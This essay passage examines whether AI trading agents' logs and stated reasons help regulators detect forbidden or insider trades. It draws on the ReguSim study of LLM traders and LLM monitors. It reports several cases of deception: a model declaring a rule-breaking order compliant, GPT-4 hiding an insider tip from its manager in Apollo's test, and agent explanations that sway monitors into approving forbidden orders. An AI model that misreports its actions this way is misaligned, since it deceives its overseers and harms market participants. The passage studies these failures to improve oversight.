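If the legality of a trade depends on what an agent knew, the agent's stated reasons seem like the obvious evidence. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reasons help a monitor recognize forbidden orders. It used four models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

In the first part, each model traded one simulated asset for ten days, starting with $100,000 and making three decisions a day. The rules varied by setting, and one setting, based on mainland China's market, banned trades at prices more than 10% from the previous close. Some prompts told the model to maximize profit or to avoid detection. A program checked every order and blocked any that broke a rule or the account couldn't cover.

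The program rejected 8.9% of Astra's orders, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 18.9% of Kimi's. Too few of Flash's sessions finished for a comparison. Astra's rate was low partly because it traded cautiously, placing no orders in about 42% of its sessions.

An earlier run with another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, shows how much a model's statements can differ from its actions. The model noted that the price had risen 15.4%, well above the 10% limit, then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and declared that the order complied with all the rules.

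The second part tested the models as monitors. Luo and colleagues generated 900 trading records. Half belonged to one of five kinds of market manipulation, such as spoofing, and none involved insider trading. Each monitor received one marked record, with up to four neighboring records on each side, and had to classify the marked record as part of a manipulation or not. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged records that are part of a manipulation.

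| Monitor | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.6% | 62.6% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.4% | 61.6% | 76.7% |
| Claude Fable | 70.0% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% | 59.5% | 91.7% |
| Fixed rules | 70.0% | 79.7% | 72.2% |
| Logistic regression | 89.2% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, easily beat the language models. The comparison favors it, though, because it was trained on 900 labeled examples from the same generator as the test data, while the language models had seen none. Real surveillance has few such examples. The language models also did 8 to 18 percentage points worse when the traders' names no longer hinted at their roles.

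Precision would be far lower in a real market, where manipulation is rarer. Claude Fable's scores imply that it flagged roughly a quarter of the records without manipulation, so if one record in 1,000 involved manipulation, about one in 330 of its alerts would be correct.

In the third part, the monitors reviewed 256 orders from the earlier DeepSeek V4 Pro traders. The program had rejected half of these orders. The monitors first saw the rules, the account and the order. They then reviewed the same orders with the trader's stated reasons added, and a third time with the reasons and an instruction to check the rules explicitly. The table shows how often each monitor wrongly approved a forbidden order.

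| Monitor | Order only | With reasons | With reasons and explicit checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% |

Seeing the reasons didn't clearly help any of the monitors, and it made Claude Fable worse. Claude Fable wrongly approved 19 of the 128 forbidden orders with the reasons and eight without them. When it had the reasons and was also instructed to check, it wrongly approved two. The changes for the other three models were small enough to be due to chance. Luo and colleagues didn't test explicit checking without the reasons, so the reasons may have been useless even in the best condition.

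The monitors in ReguSim already had nearly all the facts they needed, so an agent's explanation could do little except persuade them. But in an insider trading case, the orders don't show the crucial fact, which is where the information came from. ReguSim is therefore a good reason to distrust an agent's explanations, but not to discard its other records.

### What an agent's records could prove

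An agent's log can contain its inputs (such as prompts, emails and search results), its stated reasons, and its orders. The inputs are the most useful to an investigator. If the log shows that a draft merger agreement entered the agent's prompt at 9:40 and that the agent bought its first shares at 9:41, the regulator has evidence that the agent had inside information before it traded, which market data cannot provide.

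The agents' stated reasons are much less reliable. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' plans and explanations may be plausible after-the-fact justifications rather than causes of their actions. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites a similar finding about trading agents. Barton and colleagues observed something similar in real customers' agents. In 45% of decisions to open a position, the agent stated how far the price could move before the exchange would close the position at a loss. Agents that stated this took positions of the same size as those that didn't, and the exchange closed their positions at a loss more often.

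Still, a confession deserves more weight than a denial. An agent can easily write an innocent explanation even if it is false, but if it mentions a confidential merger in a note, it must have learned of the merger from some source. In Apollo's test, GPT-4's private reasoning usually acknowledged that trading on the tip was wrong, while its report to the manager hid the tip, so an investigator with only the report would have learned nothing useful.

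Investigators could rerun the decision instead of relying on explanations, giving the same model the same inputs many times, with and without the suspicious document. If it bought the stock in 80 of 100 runs with the document and in 4 of 100 without it, the document very probably caused the purchase. Reruns would also give an innocent owner a way to rebut the EU's presumption of use, something Poelzig and Dittrich consider nearly impossible.

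Removing an input can show whether it affected an agent's trades, as it did in Wang's experiments. The agents sold 31.4% of the stocks they held that had just received a bad headline when they could read the news, and 31.2% when Wang hid it. The headlines therefore made almost no difference to those sales, even though the agents gave news as a reason for 29% of their decisions overall. This method works only if someone has kept the complete inputs and settings and the AI company still offers the same version of the model.

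Storing the records would cost a large broker little. Barton and colleagues' 3,505 accounts used about 70 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in three weeks. At four bytes per token, that is 280 gigabytes, or 80 megabytes per account. At the same rate, 150,000 accounts would produce about 200 terabytes a year. Securing the records, keeping old models available and paying people to examine the records would cost more than storage.

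Privacy is a more serious objection. An agent's inputs may include its owner's medical appointments, family messages and work email. A broker that collected them all would also hold unpublished information about many companies, which its own employees could misuse. As a partial solution, the customer or the AI company could keep the full log and give the broker only a short code calculated from the text of each input. Wang's benchmark uses such codes to show which data each run used. A regulator that already had the merger agreement could calculate its code and look for a match without reading anyone's email. But changing a single word would change the code, so this check would miss a summary of the agreement.

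The fingerprints would also reveal whether someone had edited the log later, which the owner has an obvious motive to do. At present, an owner may be better off with no log. In Poelzig and Dittrich's reading, the regulator has to show that the information entered the agent, and the EU's AI Act doesn't require records that would help show this. The Act requires extensive record-keeping for "high-risk" systems, but lawmakers deliberately left securities trading out of that category because financial rules already covered it.

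The proposed "compliance by design" defense would partly reverse this incentive, because an owner would need records to prove that the safeguards existed and worked. Brokers could go further and require a sealed log before connecting an agent to an account. They would need to read the log only if the account made a suspiciously well-timed purchase of shares in a takeover target.
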